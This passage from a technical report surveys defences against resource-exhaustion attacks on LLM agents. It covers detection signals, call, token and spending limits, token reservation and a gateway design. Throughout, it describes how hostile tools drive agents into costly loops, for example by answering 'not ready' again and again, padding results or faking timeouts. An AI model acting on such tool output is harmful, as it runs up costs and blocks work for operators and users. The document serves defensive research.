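The test kept 25 queries running at once on one machine, and the attack applied to all of them. If they contributed equally to peak cache use, each took up about 3% of the cache, so a single hostile session would do much less damage. The result matters most to organisations that run their own models on a few machines, where one popular hostile tool could reach many sessions at once. A large provider can spread the load over far more hardware, and its customers would be more likely to notice the attack through a larger bill or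 an exhausted allowance.

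## Signs of a runaway session

When a hostile tool prolongs a session, the session often still ends in a correct answer, so the operator has to detect the attack from the session's length and cost. A late alarm is much more useful against this attack than against data theft. If the gateway stops the office assistant at its 13th model call instead of its 40th, the provider processes 104,000 input tokens instead of 860,000.

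The gateway can compute six signals from the trace. The window of 20 calls is only an example.

| Signal | How the gateway computes it |
|---|---|
| Input growth | Input tokens of this model call, minus those of the previous one |
| Repeated calls | How often one tool has received the same or nearly the same arguments in the last 20 calls |
| Cycles among tools | How many times the session has gone round the same two or more tools |
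| Repeated errors | How often one tool has failed in the same way in the last 20 calls |
| Length for the task type | Calls and total tokens, compared with past sessions on similar tasks |
| Spending without verified progress | Cost since the host last confirmed a finished piece of work |

### Input growth

Zhang and colleagues published an exact rule for the first signal. Let p_t be the input tokens of model call t, and let Δp_t = p_t − p_(t−1) be the growth since the previous call. The rule fires if

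Δp_t > A, or (Δp_t / p_1 > R and Δp_t > M)

A is an absolute limit, R is a ratio to the session's first input, and M is a minimum size. Without M, a 400-token result would set off the alarm in a session that began with 100 tokens.

| Setting | A | R | M | Growth that fires it in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5,000 | 2 | 2,000 | Over 4,000 tokens |
| Moderate | 10,000 | 3 | 2,000 | Over 6,000 tokens |
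| Relaxed | 50,000 | 10 | 2,000 | Over 20,000 tokens |

In the last column, the rule does not fire at any setting, however many calls the assistant makes, because the assistant's first input is 2,000 tokens and each tool result adds only 1,000. The rule measures how fast the input grows, but much of the cost comes from how often the host resends it.

The growth rule works well on attacks that return a lot of text early. Zhang and colleagues replayed one recorded attack of each of their six types with all their limits at the moderate setting, then again without the growth rule. The table gives the cost up to and including the call at which a limit stopped the session.

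| Attack | With the growth rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repetition | $0.022 | $0.151 |
| Results that change format | $0.024 | $0.100 |
| Chain across several tools | $0.128 | $0.128 |
| Small results first, larger ones later | $0.020 | $0.128 |
| Requests for long model output | $0.010 | $0.114 |
| Results adjusted to the agent's behaviour | $0.008 | $0.117 |

Removing the rule delayed the stop from turn 2 to turns 4–6 for four types, and from turn 3 to turn 5 for the type that began with small results. It did not affect the chain across tools. The triggers were very short, which probably kept the first input small and the rule near its most sensitive. A host whose standing instructions are long would get later warnings. Claude Code, which starts at about 12,800 tokens, would get a warning only when the input grew by more than 10,000 tokens at once.

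The moderate rule fired on 2 of 1,050 honest runs (0.19%), both with a very small first input. Counting any first input under 768 tokens as 768 removes both false alarms but raises the average share of the attacks' cost that gets through from 4.13% to 5.05%. Zhang and colleagues found this correction after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. A plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens also produced no false alarms, but it acted later, at turn 4.67 on average against 2.33 for the corrected rule, and let through 26.1% of the cost.

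Zhang and colleagues ran 210 scenarios on four models, one of them through two providers, for a total of 1,050 runs. These runs averaged only about three turns, so they provide little evidence about long sessions. A smaller test is reassuring on that point, since the growth rule let all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps finish.

The check takes a few microseconds, but the gateway has to estimate the size of the next input because the provider hasn't counted it yet. If the host trims old results, the gateway should also measure new ones separately. Otherwise the trimming can offset the new results, and a looping session will show no growth.

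### Repeated calls and cycles

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that counts repeated tool calls over a rolling window. It puts the arguments in a fixed order, removes values that change every time, such as timestamps, and counts matching calls. It checks results and verified changes in the same way. The gateway uses fixed thresholds and no second model.

A check for exact repeats misses loops in which the arguments vary. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the hostile tool returns partial results and refers the agent to the next page, so every call has a new page number. A model may also reword its search after a poor result, without prompting from the tool.

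The gateway can catch some of these by ignoring numbers and identifiers, or by measuring how many words two calls share. The searches "supplier price 2025" and "supplier price 2026" share two of their four distinct words, a similarity of 0.5. Looser matching also flags an agent reading a 40-page manual one page at a time. Comparing results helps distinguish the two cases, because each page of a manual contains new text, while a stalled tool may return the same text again. However, a hostile tool can vary its results, and one of the attacks in the table above changed the form and length of its text from turn to turn.

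Counting identical calls also fails on a loop that runs through several tools, such as the one that checks, improves and approves the assistant's notes. The notes change on every round, so the arguments do too. The gateway can instead compare only the tools' names and test whether the last six calls are the same three tools twice in the same order, but one unrelated call in the middle breaks that pattern. A more reliable method links two calls when text from the first call's result reappears in the second call's arguments, as Zavrak's detector does, and counts rounds along those links.

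### Repeated errors

The gateway should count temporary failures, such as a timeout, separately from permanent ones, such as a missing permission. It should rely on its own observations where possible, since a hostile tool can report any failure as temporary. Chen and colleagues allow recovery from a temporary failure only when the host has independent evidence of it.

Some retry loops produce no tool errors. In LiteRAG, an open-source project, Hou and colleagues found a planner that kept asking the model for a plan until the program could parse the reply. The program discarded its parsing errors, so a trace would show repeated model calls with no tool calls between them. The gateway should therefore count model calls too.

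### Comparison with past sessions

A session that is long for its task is suspicious even if no two of its calls look alike. The gateway records how many calls and tokens past sessions of each task type used, and flags a new session that exceeds nearly all of them. The host should set the task type from the user's request at the start of the session, because planted text could otherwise cause the model to choose a type with a higher limit.

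Chen and colleagues estimate how many tokens a step of a task should need. They take the token count of the most demanding step in each past task, find a high percentile of those counts, and add a margin estimated on tasks left out of the calculation. They use only steps that the host has confirmed as complete.

To set the margin, they rank n past tasks by how far each exceeded its estimate and take the one in position

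⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of honest tasks that the operator is willing to flag. The position cannot be larger than n, so the operator needs at least 19 past tasks for α = 5% and 99 for α = 1%. Rare kinds of task therefore cannot have a tight limit. Chen and colleagues add that the margin carries no formal guarantee.

Past sessions are also a reliable baseline only if no attack affected them. If a hostile tool has slowed every session for a month, slow sessions will look normal, so the operator should compare each task type with its own figures from before any new tool was added.

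### Spending without verified progress

For this signal, the host records the session's cost each time it confirms a finished piece of work, and the gateway tracks what the session has spent since then. The confirmation must come from the host's own check, not from a tool result containing the word "completed". In the design by Chen and colleagues, the host reads the state of the business application, such as an order record, and compares it with a condition that the agent cannot see.

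Spending without progress is the best signal for detecting the status checks that Yu and colleagues studied. Their agent created the channel and posted the message, both of which a host could confirm, and then made dozens of status calls. The host would count all spending on those calls as made without progress unless it accepted the pending status as work still to do.

Reading tasks are much harder to check. No outside system records when the office assistant has read enough to write its notes. The host could count new documents as progress, but a hostile server can supply them indefinitely.

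### The signals on one session

Suppose the office assistant searches the mail once, then calls fetch_page for the supplier's website, and a hostile server keeps replying that the page is not ready until the session reaches 40 model calls. The table compares two versions of this attack with a legitimate 40-call session that reads a different public page each time. The limits are illustrative, and the cost counts input at the uncached Claude Sonnet 5 price.

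| Signal and limit | Same address each time | Address with a new number each time | Honest research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rule, moderate | Never fires | Never fires | Fires if one page exceeds 6,000 tokens |
| 5 identical calls | Call 6 | Never fires | Never fires |
| 5 calls that differ only in numbers | Call 6 | Call 6 | Fires on a long document split into pages |
| 3 rounds of the same tools | Never fires | Never fires | Fires if the agent alternates between searching and reading |
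| 3 errors of one kind | Never fires, because the server reports no error | Never fires | Fires if several links are dead |
| 12 calls, the usual maximum for meeting notes | Call 13 | Call 13 | Call 13, unless research has its own task type |
| $0.10 without verified progress | Call 9 | Call 9 | Depends on whether the host counts new pages as progress |

Three of the signals catch both attacks by the 13th call, and all three can also fire on the honest session.

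### Honest work that resembles an attack

Polling, which means checking repeatedly whether something has finished, is the hardest case. An agent waiting for a data export it started makes identical calls, gets identical results and does no work in the meantime. A hostile customer's status tool produces the same record. Inspecting the tool in advance does not reliably show whether it is hostile, since the MCP scanners that Yu and colleagues used raised no alerts on the tool specifications they tested.

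An operator can remove much of this ambiguity by having the host check the status itself, which uses no model tokens, and call the model only when the status changes. Repeated polling by the model then has fewer innocent explanations.

Long research tasks produce large results and long sessions even without an attacker. In the attack-free test run described earlier, one search returned about 2.5 million characters, which would have set off the growth rule even at its relaxed setting. Coding agents run the same test command after every edit, which looks like a repeated call, and alternate between editing and testing, which looks like a cycle. Opening a 1,000-line source file can add 10,000 tokens at once. The gateway can restart its count of repeats whenever the host detects that the files have changed, but an agent that keeps making and undoing the same edit would also reset the count.

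Runaway sessions have so many benign causes that most alarms will come from sessions that are not under attack. At the growth rule's measured rate, an operator with 100,000 sessions a day would see about 190 false alarms a day. These are less of a nuisance than false alarms about data theft, because a benign runaway session costs as much as an attacked one.

### Finding loops before release

Some runaway sessions come from faults that a developer could find in the code before any user pays for them. Hou and colleagues looked for what they call infinite agentic loops, in which the program can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents with no effective limit. Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads Python code without running it, in four steps:

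1. It translates the project into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits. This covers eight popular agent frameworks, which often create loops through settings instead of visible loop statements.
2. It builds a graph of how these parts lead to one another and finds every cycle that an agent can enter and that repeats something costly or keeps adding to stored data.
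3. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A cap on an inner agent does not stop an outer evaluator from calling that agent again.
4. A language model, GPT-5.5, removes candidates that turn out to be harmless.

Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 public projects. The first three steps produced 340 candidates, and the model cut them to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code and confirmed 68 of those, in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms all had an effective limit that the scan missed, such as a framework's default.

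| Loop without an effective limit | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry after a failed result | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation among several agents | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 | 8 |
| Message that re-enters the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, or an evaluator that sends work back | 5 | 4 |

One failure was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty or malformed answer, the program added a request for a proper answer to the conversation and tried again, with no limit on attempts. The loop normally ends after one or two tries, so testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem. In 26 of the 68 cases, whether the loop ended depended on the model's output.

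The 47 projects are under 1% of those scanned, but the true share is higher because the scan misses some loops. The researchers found seven missed loops by reviewing alerts from two other methods, a coding agent and direct questions to a language model. The coding agent found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures and the direct questions found 23, using several times as many tokens as IAL-Scan. The comparison favours IAL-Scan, since the 68 are its own findings and the test used only projects where it had already found candidates. IAL-Scan's last step is also unstable. Two repeat runs kept 64 and 60 of the 68 real failures, so a developer with enough time for review should read all 340 candidates, or run the last step several times and combine the results.

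The scan cannot find a session that makes 39 pointless calls under a cap of 40, because the loop has a limit and nothing in the code shows that the calls are pointless. It also assumes that the tools are trustworthy. It therefore helps against accidental loops and outsiders who exploit them, but detecting hostile tools still requires the trace.

*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests for a different kind of exhaustion, in which requests fill the memory or disk of the server that runs the agent. Its tool, AgentDoS, searches the agent's code for places where a user can influence how much data the program stores and no check limits the amount. It also determines whether the program frees that data after one exchange, at the end of the session, or never. AgentDoS then uses a language model to write ordinary-looking requests and sends them to a running copy of the agent.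 It measures how much memory or disk they use and refines the most promising ones until the agent stops responding.

AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents, and 15 of the flaws have entries in the CVE catalogue. All 36 were real, because the tool reports a flaw only after the agent has stopped responding. Each agent ran on the smallest machine its documentation allowed, or on one with 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk if the documentation gave no minimum, so a larger server would take longer to fill. Testing each agent took about six processor-hours and cost about $44.

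Luo and colleagues put the tool's recall at 94.7%, which is probably too high. They counted only two missed flaws, both from a sample of 103 operations that the tool had not flagged. If the same share of the roughly 2,000 unflagged operations had flaws, the tool would have missed about 39 and found only about half of the total. Two cases are too few to estimate recall precisely, but they are enough to cast doubt on the 94.7% figure.

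These flaws can be invisible in the trace of any single session. One of the agents downloaded files for literature reviews and limited the length of each session and the time for each download, but it never deleted the files, so they accumulated over many sessions that each looked normal. An attacker can also fill most of the space beforehand, so the user who triggers the failure may be innocent. The operator therefore needs to track each user's total storage across sessions, which token counts do not measure.

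The public package for *Autonomy Comes with Costs* contains the 20 agents and the comparison tools, but access to AgentDoS requires a formal request and a review. Developers can still apply its first step by hand, by listing every place where the agent stores data and checking what limits the data's size and when the program deletes it.

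## Call limits, token budgets and spending caps

Limits stop a runaway session whatever its cause, and the model can't be relied on to stop on its own. Zhang and colleagues ran one of their attacks eleven times on Llama 3.3. The median run ended after a single model call, but the longest processed about 2,400 times the size of its first input.

The table shows the limits Zhang and colleagues tested, in three strengths, and the limits Chen and colleagues used. A turn is one model call plus the tool calls the model requests in it.

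| Limit | Zhang, strict | Zhang, moderate | Zhang, relaxed | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of one model call | – | – | – | 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, depending on the model |
| Input of one model call | 8,000 tokens | 20,000 | 100,000 | – |
| Time for one tool call | – | – | – | 120 seconds |
| Tool calls in one turn | 2 | 3 | 5 | – |
| Tool calls in a session | 10 | 15 | 30 | 400 |
| Model calls in a session | – | – | – | 100 |
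| Tool turns in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 | – |
| Tokens in a session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | Set separately for each model and type of task |
| Spending in a session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 | – |

### From one model call to the whole bill

The narrowest limit caps the model's output in one call. At Claude Sonnet 5 prices, 16,000 output tokens cost $0.16, so a single call within Chen's limit could cost more than Zhang's moderate allowance for a whole session. The output limit also lets the gateway calculate a call's maximum cost before the call runs, which is necessary to enforce a budget exactly.

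A limit on result size keeps a huge search result out of the conversation, but it applies to each result separately, so many medium-sized results can still add up to a large bill. Cutting a result short can also lead the model to make more calls to get the rest, so a call limit is needed too. Providers also limit request size. In two of 25 live attack sessions that Zhang and colleagues ran, the provider rejected an oversized request before the researchers' own limits took effect.

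Timeouts catch tools that hang, but a hostile server can avoid them by instantly replying "not ready". Timeouts also leave it unclear whether an action happened. For example, a mail tool that timed out may or may not have sent the message. Before repeating such a call, the gateway that Chen and colleagues describe checks the application's own records to see whether the action happened.

Call limits address loops directly. A cap on calls per turn limits parallel calls, such as twenty searches launched at once, and a cap per session limits calls made in sequence. The gateway should count calls across all tools, because an attack that moves the agent from tool to tool can make only a few calls to each. Call limits also make costs depend less on the choice of model. When Zhang and colleagues cut off 44 recorded attacks after two to four turns, the gap in cost amplification between the more and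 less affected groups of models shrank from about 4-fold to 1.5-fold.

A call limit has to be low to save much money. Chen and colleagues set theirs at 100 model calls, which would still let the office assistant spend $10.30 on uncached input. They can set it that high because their token budgets normally stop a session first.

A depth limit caps how many consecutive tool turns an agent may take before giving a final answer. If agents can start other agents, the operator also needs to limit the number of delegation levels and how many agents each one may start. Otherwise, the 40 sessions in the earlier delegation example could each spend a $0.10 allowance, for a total of $4.

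Token and spending limits catch what the narrower limits miss, because every extra call, long result or long answer adds to the same total. A token limit counts all tokens equally, while a spending cap reflects what the operator pays. Ten cents buys 50,000 uncached input tokens at Claude Sonnet 5's price and about 667,000 at the Mistral Small 4 price that Zhang and colleagues used. A $0.10 cap would stop the office assistant's runaway session at the 9th call on Sonnet 5 and the 36th on Mistral Small 4.

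A spending cap fails if the software doesn't know a model's price. In Docker Agent, a program for running agents, a model without price data adds nothing to the spending total. Docker's *Budget* explains that the software shows a warning and lets the operator enter a price by hand. An operator who runs a model on its own machines should enter a price or use a token limit instead.

### What frameworks do by default

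Most developers build agents on a framework, which supplies the loop that calls the model and runs the tools. Several frameworks offer limits but leave them off by default.

| Framework | Limit on turns or steps | Limit on tokens or money | When the session reaches a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | None by default | None by default | Ends with an error result |
| Docker Agent | Optional | None by default | Ends with a message naming the budget |
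| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns in version 0.6.0 | Not among the run settings described | Raises an error, or returns an answer the developer prepared |
| LangGraph | Built-in step limit, which the developer can raise | – | Stops with an error |

The entry for Anthropic's kit comes from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which recommends setting a budget for agents in production. OpenAI's *Runner* confirms that its kit has a built-in turn limit, and the figure of 10 comes from a copy of the reference documentation hosted by Tessl. Ten turns would limit the office assistant to $0.13 of uncached input. LangChain, which makes LangGraph, warns that complex programs may reach LangGraph's default limit naturally. Its example raises the limit to 1,000 steps, which removes most of the protection if a developer copies it to get past an error.

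Anthropic advises counting one turn for each round of tool calls plus one for the final answer. An assistant that searches mail, then fetches a page, then writes meeting notes therefore needs three turns. With a limit of two, it would stop before writing the notes, and the operator would still pay for the research. OpenAI's *Running agents* shows how a developer can return a prepared message at the limit, such as a request to narrow the question, instead of an error.

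Limits also reset at different times. In the Claude Agent SDK, if a user's message is waiting when the turn limit stops the agent, that message starts a new turn count. The spending total carries over between messages until the user clears the conversation, so the spending cap is more dependable than the turn limit in a chat product.

Docker sensibly makes agents that name the same budget share it, so starting more agents does not raise the spending limit. Its time limit counts only the time agents spend working, so a session does not time out while the user is reading.

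A session's total does not carry over to a new session or a new customer. With a cap of $0.10 a session, the company in the earlier example could still lose $1,000 a day to a hostile tool, compared with $8,200 without a cap. The company also needs limits per user and for the whole organisation. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the provider enforce a ceiling for each account, that the company divide its allowance among applications, and that users be able to tighten the limit on their own tasks but never raise it. The account ceiling should be the last limit reached, because it stops every agent on the account, including those behaving normally.

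### The runaway session under moderate limits

Suppose a hostile server keeps the office assistant's page-fetching tool busy, so that the session would reach 40 model calls if no limit stopped it. Each call except the last requests one tool call, and each result adds 1,000 tokens. The table shows when each of Zhang's moderate limits would stop the session on its own. The totals include the call at which the limit acts.

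| Limit | Stops at model call | Input tokens processed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tool turns in a row | 6 | 27,000 |
| 50,000 tokens a session, adding up every call's input | 9 | 54,000 |
| $0.10, without caching | 9 | 54,000 |
| 15 tool calls a session | 16 | 152,000 |
| 20,000 tokens in one model input | 20 | 230,000 |
| $0.10, with caching | 21 | 252,000 |
| 3 tool calls in one turn | Never | – |

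The depth limit stops the session first, at the sixth model call, after about $0.05 of uncached input. Without any limit the session would have cost $1.72. The growth rule never triggers because the results are too small.

The result for the session token limit depends on how the gateway counts tokens. Zhang and colleagues describe this limit only as a bound on "absolute prompt-token mass", which could mean the sum of all inputs or the size of the current conversation. They probably sum the inputs, because a growing conversation would always reach the 20,000-token limit on a single input before it reached the session limit of 50,000. In this example, the conversation would not pass 50,000 tokens until the 50th call, 41 calls later than the sum would. An operator should therefore settle which count applies before copying the number.

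The same limits would also end a legitimate session. The office assistant's ordinary 10-call session would stop at the sixth call, or at the ninth if the operator removed the depth limit.

### What fixed limits cost honest users

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded multi-turn attacks through the full set of limits at each of the three strengths. At least one limit stopped the attack in all 123 replays. This is limited evidence because a recorded attacker cannot react to the limits and because the growth rule accounted for nearly all the stops. When they later repeated the test with a looser depth rule, the growth rule triggered first in 40 of the 41 attacks and the token limits in the other.

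To test the remaining limits, they built seven artificial traces, most of which grew too slowly to trigger the growth rule. The limits stopped all seven, at a cost of no more than $0.105. In the live test, the limits stopped 23 of the 25 attack sessions before the next model call, and the provider's size ceiling stopped the other two. In a separate live test on Mistral's service, all 10 attacks were blocked and all 20 honest tasks finished, but the honest tasks had only four steps each, too few to reach the depth limit.

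Zhang and colleagues found that the moderate depth limit interrupted all 60 of the longer legitimate workflows at turn 6, although the growth rule had let them finish. This was almost certain in advance, because a task that needs eight tool turns cannot finish in five.

The researchers then changed the rule to enforce the depth limit only when the conversation is also growing suspiciously. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the limits together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. The $0.10 spending cap stopped seven of the workflows, at a median of turn 13. Because the researchers designed the new rule on these same 60 workflows, it still needs to be tested on others to confirm that it doesn't interrupt them.

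The change also reduces protection. A tool that returns short status messages makes the conversation grow slowly, and so does the hostile server in the table above. The new rule would probably let both continue until they hit the token or spending limit. The office assistant would then stop at the 9th call instead of the 6th, or at the 21st if the operator relies on the spending cap alone and caching works well.

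### Releasing money after verified progress

A cap low enough to hinder an attacker is often too low for a long legitimate task. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by starting each session with a small budget and raising it only when the host, rather than the model or a tool, confirmed progress. Each workflow had ten milestones that the host could check. The cap started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 after seven milestones and $0.16 after all ten.

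They ran 24 workflows on Mistral Small 4 under this policy and again under a fixed cap of $0.10.

| | Fixed cap of $0.10 | Cap raised with verified progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the cap before finishing | 9 | 0 |
| Failed because of a tool | 2 | 2 |
| Mean cost of a session | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The progress-based cap cost more per session but less per completed task, about $0.12 compared with $0.18, because the nine interrupted sessions had cost money without producing an answer.

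The comparison does not show whether the verification or the extra money made the difference. The median session under the progress-based policy cost $0.114, so the fixed cap was below the typical cost of the work. A fixed cap of $0.16 might have let just as many tasks finish, but the researchers did not test one. Verification helps when an attacked session makes no progress, because it limits the loss to about $0.10 instead of $0.16, but none of these 24 workflows involved an attack. Many hostile tools eventually deliver real results, and sessions using them would also get the higher budget.

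Caching also affected the result. The two policies took turns going first on each task. The fixed cap succeeded on 4 of 12 tasks when it ran first, with an empty cache, and on 9 of 12 when it ran second. The progress-based policy succeeded on 11 of 12 in both positions. A task can therefore fail under a cap set close to its usual cost if the cache happens to be empty, so the operator should base the cap on uncached prices or leave a wide margin.

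This test used a single model, with the other limits switched off. In a smaller test on another provider's service, 9 of 12 tasks were completed. The cap did not interrupt any of the 12, and the other three failed for unrelated reasons.

In reading tasks such as the meeting notes, the host has nothing to check progress against, so the operator can only set a fixed cap for each type of task.

### Reserving tokens before a call

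Suppose a session has a cap of 200,000 tokens and has used 150,000. Two of its agents are each about to make a model call that could use up to 30,000. If they check the balance separately, each finds that its call would bring the total to 180,000, which the cap allows. Both calls run, and if both use their full 30,000, the total reaches 210,000. This is the race among agents that Khan found in real incidents.

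The remedy is to reserve tokens before the call starts. The gateway calculates the largest number of tokens the call could use, called the quote, and deducts it from the available balance. After the call, the gateway records the number actually used and returns the rest to the balance.

Suppose each call has 18,000 tokens of input and may write up to 12,000.

| Event | Used | Reserved | Available |
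|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 150,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Agent A reserves 30,000 | 150,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Agent B asks for 30,000 and has to wait | 150,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| A writes only 1,000 tokens, so its call settles at 19,000 | 169,000 | 0 | 31,000 |
| B reserves 30,000 | 169,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| B writes 3,000 tokens, so its call settles at 21,000 | 190,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Both calls run and the total never exceeds the cap, provided the gateway checks the balance and deducts the quote in one atomic step. Otherwise, the same race condition can occur during the reservation.

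This method adds delay and sometimes refuses calls unnecessarily. The quote includes the maximum output, which most calls never reach. If the operator allowed 32,000 output tokens, each of these calls would reserve 50,000, and the method would refuse a call that needed only 19,000 even if the session had 45,000 left. A lower output limit makes reservations more accurate but cuts off more long answers.

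Chen and colleagues add rules for calls that go wrong. The tokens a failed call used still count. If the connection breaks and the gateway cannot determine what a call consumed, the reservation stays in place until the usage is known. If the provider reports more tokens than the quote allowed, the gateway ends the session because it can no longer guarantee the cap.

The two frameworks that document when they check spending are less strict. Anthropic compares spending with the cap after each response arrives, so a session can exceed the cap by the cost of that response plus whatever other running agents spend before they stop. Docker checks between turns, so a session can exceed the cap by the cost of the turn in progress. Both recommend leaving headroom. Zhang's spending cap also acts only after a call has crossed it. The excess is small for a single agent with short answers, but ten agents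 running in parallel could each add one expensive call.

### One budget for each subtask

Bounded Autonomy, a design by Chen and colleagues, combines reservation with verified progress. Before the agent starts, the host divides the task into subtasks and fixes their order, the tools each may use and when each counts as finished. The agent can decide how to carry out a subtask but cannot add new ones.

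The host gives each subtask one token budget, after confirming the work the subtask depends on. It takes the number of tokens such a step needed in past honest sessions or the quote for the subtask's first call, whichever is larger, and adds 2%. Retrying the subtask, restarting the agent or renaming either does not produce a second budget. When a subtask ends, the host replaces its conversation with a short set of verified facts, written by ordinary code, so that a hostile result does not carry over into later steps.

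A subtask that runs out of tokens or triggers an anomaly alarm can continue only on money from a separate recovery pool. The pool holds 10% of the session's cap and is shared by all subtasks, and the whole session gets at most three recovery attempts. The pool is never refilled, and recovery can't draw on the ordinary budget, because otherwise an attacker could cause interruptions to get more money. For each attempt, the host rebuilds the conversation from facts it has verified and leaves out the suspicious results.

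The pool only helps if it is large enough for at least one call. With the 200,000-token cap above, it would hold 20,000 tokens, and a call allowed 16,000 tokens of output would leave only 4,000 for input. Sessions with small caps therefore need a larger share, or a lower output limit during recovery.

Chen and colleagues tested the design with Qwen3.8-Flash on 127 customer-service tasks, such as airline and retail requests, from the benchmark τ²-bench. The undefended agent split tasks into subtasks the same way and had the same step limit and deadline, but none of the design's budgets, verification or recovery. The table covers the heaviest version of each attack.

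| Condition | Tokens per task, undefended | Tokens per task, defended | Tasks solved, undefended | Tasks solved, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
| One tool result padded with 512 KiB of text | 912,800 | About 211,000 | – | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |
| Up to four added messages of 128 KiB | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |

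The large saving on oversized results comes from keeping the text out of later calls. At roughly four characters to a token, 512 KiB is about 131,000 tokens, so the undefended agent's extra 733,000 tokens would correspond to processing that text five or six times. The defended agent used between 201,400 and 219,300 tokens across all four sizes tested. Limits on result size and a clean start after an interruption are both well suited to this attack because it puts all its text in one place.

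The defence cut token use by only 5.1% against the false timeouts, partly because the timeouts added few tokens. Each message was 256 bytes long, and the test allowed at most four per task. The messages added about 39,000 tokens to the undefended agent's total, and the defence removed 11,000 of those. The budgets could save many more tokens against an endless series of errors, but the researchers did not test that. The defended agent succeeded on about six more tasks than the undefended one, which could be chance.

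The defence did worst against the added messages. The percentages in the last row are tasks solved, and the agent solved fewer with the defence than without it. The defended agent used 22.5% fewer tokens overall, but about 495,000 per completed task, against 482,000 for the undefended agent. A likely reason is that every added message used up part of a budget calculated from honest sessions, and a task that received four of them could exhaust its three recovery attempts. The attacker thus made some tasks fail instead of making them use more tokens, as Kelly and colleagues had warned that limits would allow.

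Four messages of 128 KiB also raised the undefended agent's token use less than a single padded result of 64 KiB, which raised it to 285,500 tokens. Either the messages were not kept in the conversation or the sessions ended earlier, so the test is a poor guide to attacks in which a large amount of text stays in the conversation.

Recovery does most of the work of keeping tasks alive. The table combines all strengths of each attack.

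| Attack | Tasks solved without recovery | Tasks solved with recovery | Share of the recovery pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added messages | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| Padded results | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| False timeouts | 31% | 55% | 32% |

An operator who copied the budgets but left out recovery would stop most attacked sessions before they finished, including many that recovery could have saved with little extra computation. Results on a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, were similar. The defence cut token use by about 74% for the largest padded results, but the defended agent solved fewer tasks than the undefended one under the heaviest version of each of the three attacks.

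The design assumes that the host and gateway are secure, that no model call bypasses them, and that the provider enforces the output limit and reports usage honestly. It also assumes that someone can divide the task into subtasks in advance and that the host can read the result from a trusted system. Customer service meets these conditions fairly well, since a cancelled booking appears in the airline's database, but research on an open question does not.

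To set the budgets, the operator also needs enough honest sessions for each model and type of task. The telecom tasks had 210 training sessions and the airline tasks had 23. One small domain had three, too few under the paper's calibration rule, although it supplied only three of the 127 test tasks. An operator who changes models has to collect new sessions before the budgets are valid.

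## Running both sets of controls in one gateway

An operator who wants protection from both data theft and resource exhaustion has to run both sets of controls, because a token budget won't stop a theft that costs two cents and a list of approved hosts won't stop an agent from looping on one of them. The two sets also affect each other, and Natanzi and Tang warn that separate defences rarely combine well.

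Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for such a checkpoint, lists both kinds of control, including scanning tool responses for leaked credentials and exfiltration addresses and limiting each agent's calls. No published test appears to cover a gateway that enforces every control against theft and exhaustion at once. Chen and colleagues tested the steps from reserving tokens to releasing a result, and Zhang and colleagues tested usage limits placed before the next model call, but both tested only against exhaustion. The order of the other steps is based on reasoning about how each control works.

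### One call, step by step

Suppose the user types the supplier's web address into the request for meeting notes. The office assistant has searched the mail, which brought the conversation to 3,000 tokens, and now calls fetch_page with that address. The session has a $0.10 cap and has spent $0.01 on input at Claude Sonnet 5's uncached price. The other limits in the table are examples.

| Step | What the gateway does | This call |
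|---|---|---|
| Format | Checks that the tool exists and the arguments fit its declared format | One address, well formed |
| Destination | Compares the host with the tool's approved list, before looking up its name | A current supplier, on the list |
| Origin labels | Compares the host with the permitted recipients of everything in the arguments | The address matches what the user typed, so anyone may receive it |
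| Outbound quota | Counts the call, its free characters and any new host | 1 of 20 fetches, no free characters |
| Budget reservation | Sets aside the most that the next model call could cost | $0.034 of the remaining $0.09 |
| Dispatch | Records the intended call, sends it and checks any redirect | The supplier's server returns the page |
| Result size | Cuts the result at 4,000 tokens and labels it untrusted | The page has 1,000 tokens |
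| Settlement | Replaces estimates with actual use | The reservation falls to $0.028 |
| Record | Completes the entry in the trace | Sizes, labels, cost and outcome |

Fetching the page is free here, but the model uses tokens to read it. The reservation therefore covers 7,000 input tokens (the conversation plus the longest result allowed) and 2,000 output tokens. Chen and colleagues reserve tokens only when a model call is about to start. Reserving them before the tool runs extends their method and prevents the session from fetching a page that it doesn't have enough tokens left to read.

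None of the nine steps needs a model. In a live test on Mistral's service, Zhang and colleagues' usage limits took a median of 0.031 milliseconds per session, while the median session lasted 4.21 seconds. That test didn't include origin labels or outbound quotas, which would add some work. A model or a person decides only when the fixed rules cannot, for example when the recipient is unknown.

The format check comes first because the gateway can't find the destination in arguments it can't parse. The destination and label checks come before the quota so that blocked calls don't count against it. Otherwise a hostile page could use up the quota by making the assistant attempt 20 fetches to forbidden hosts, and the session could not then open the supplier's site.

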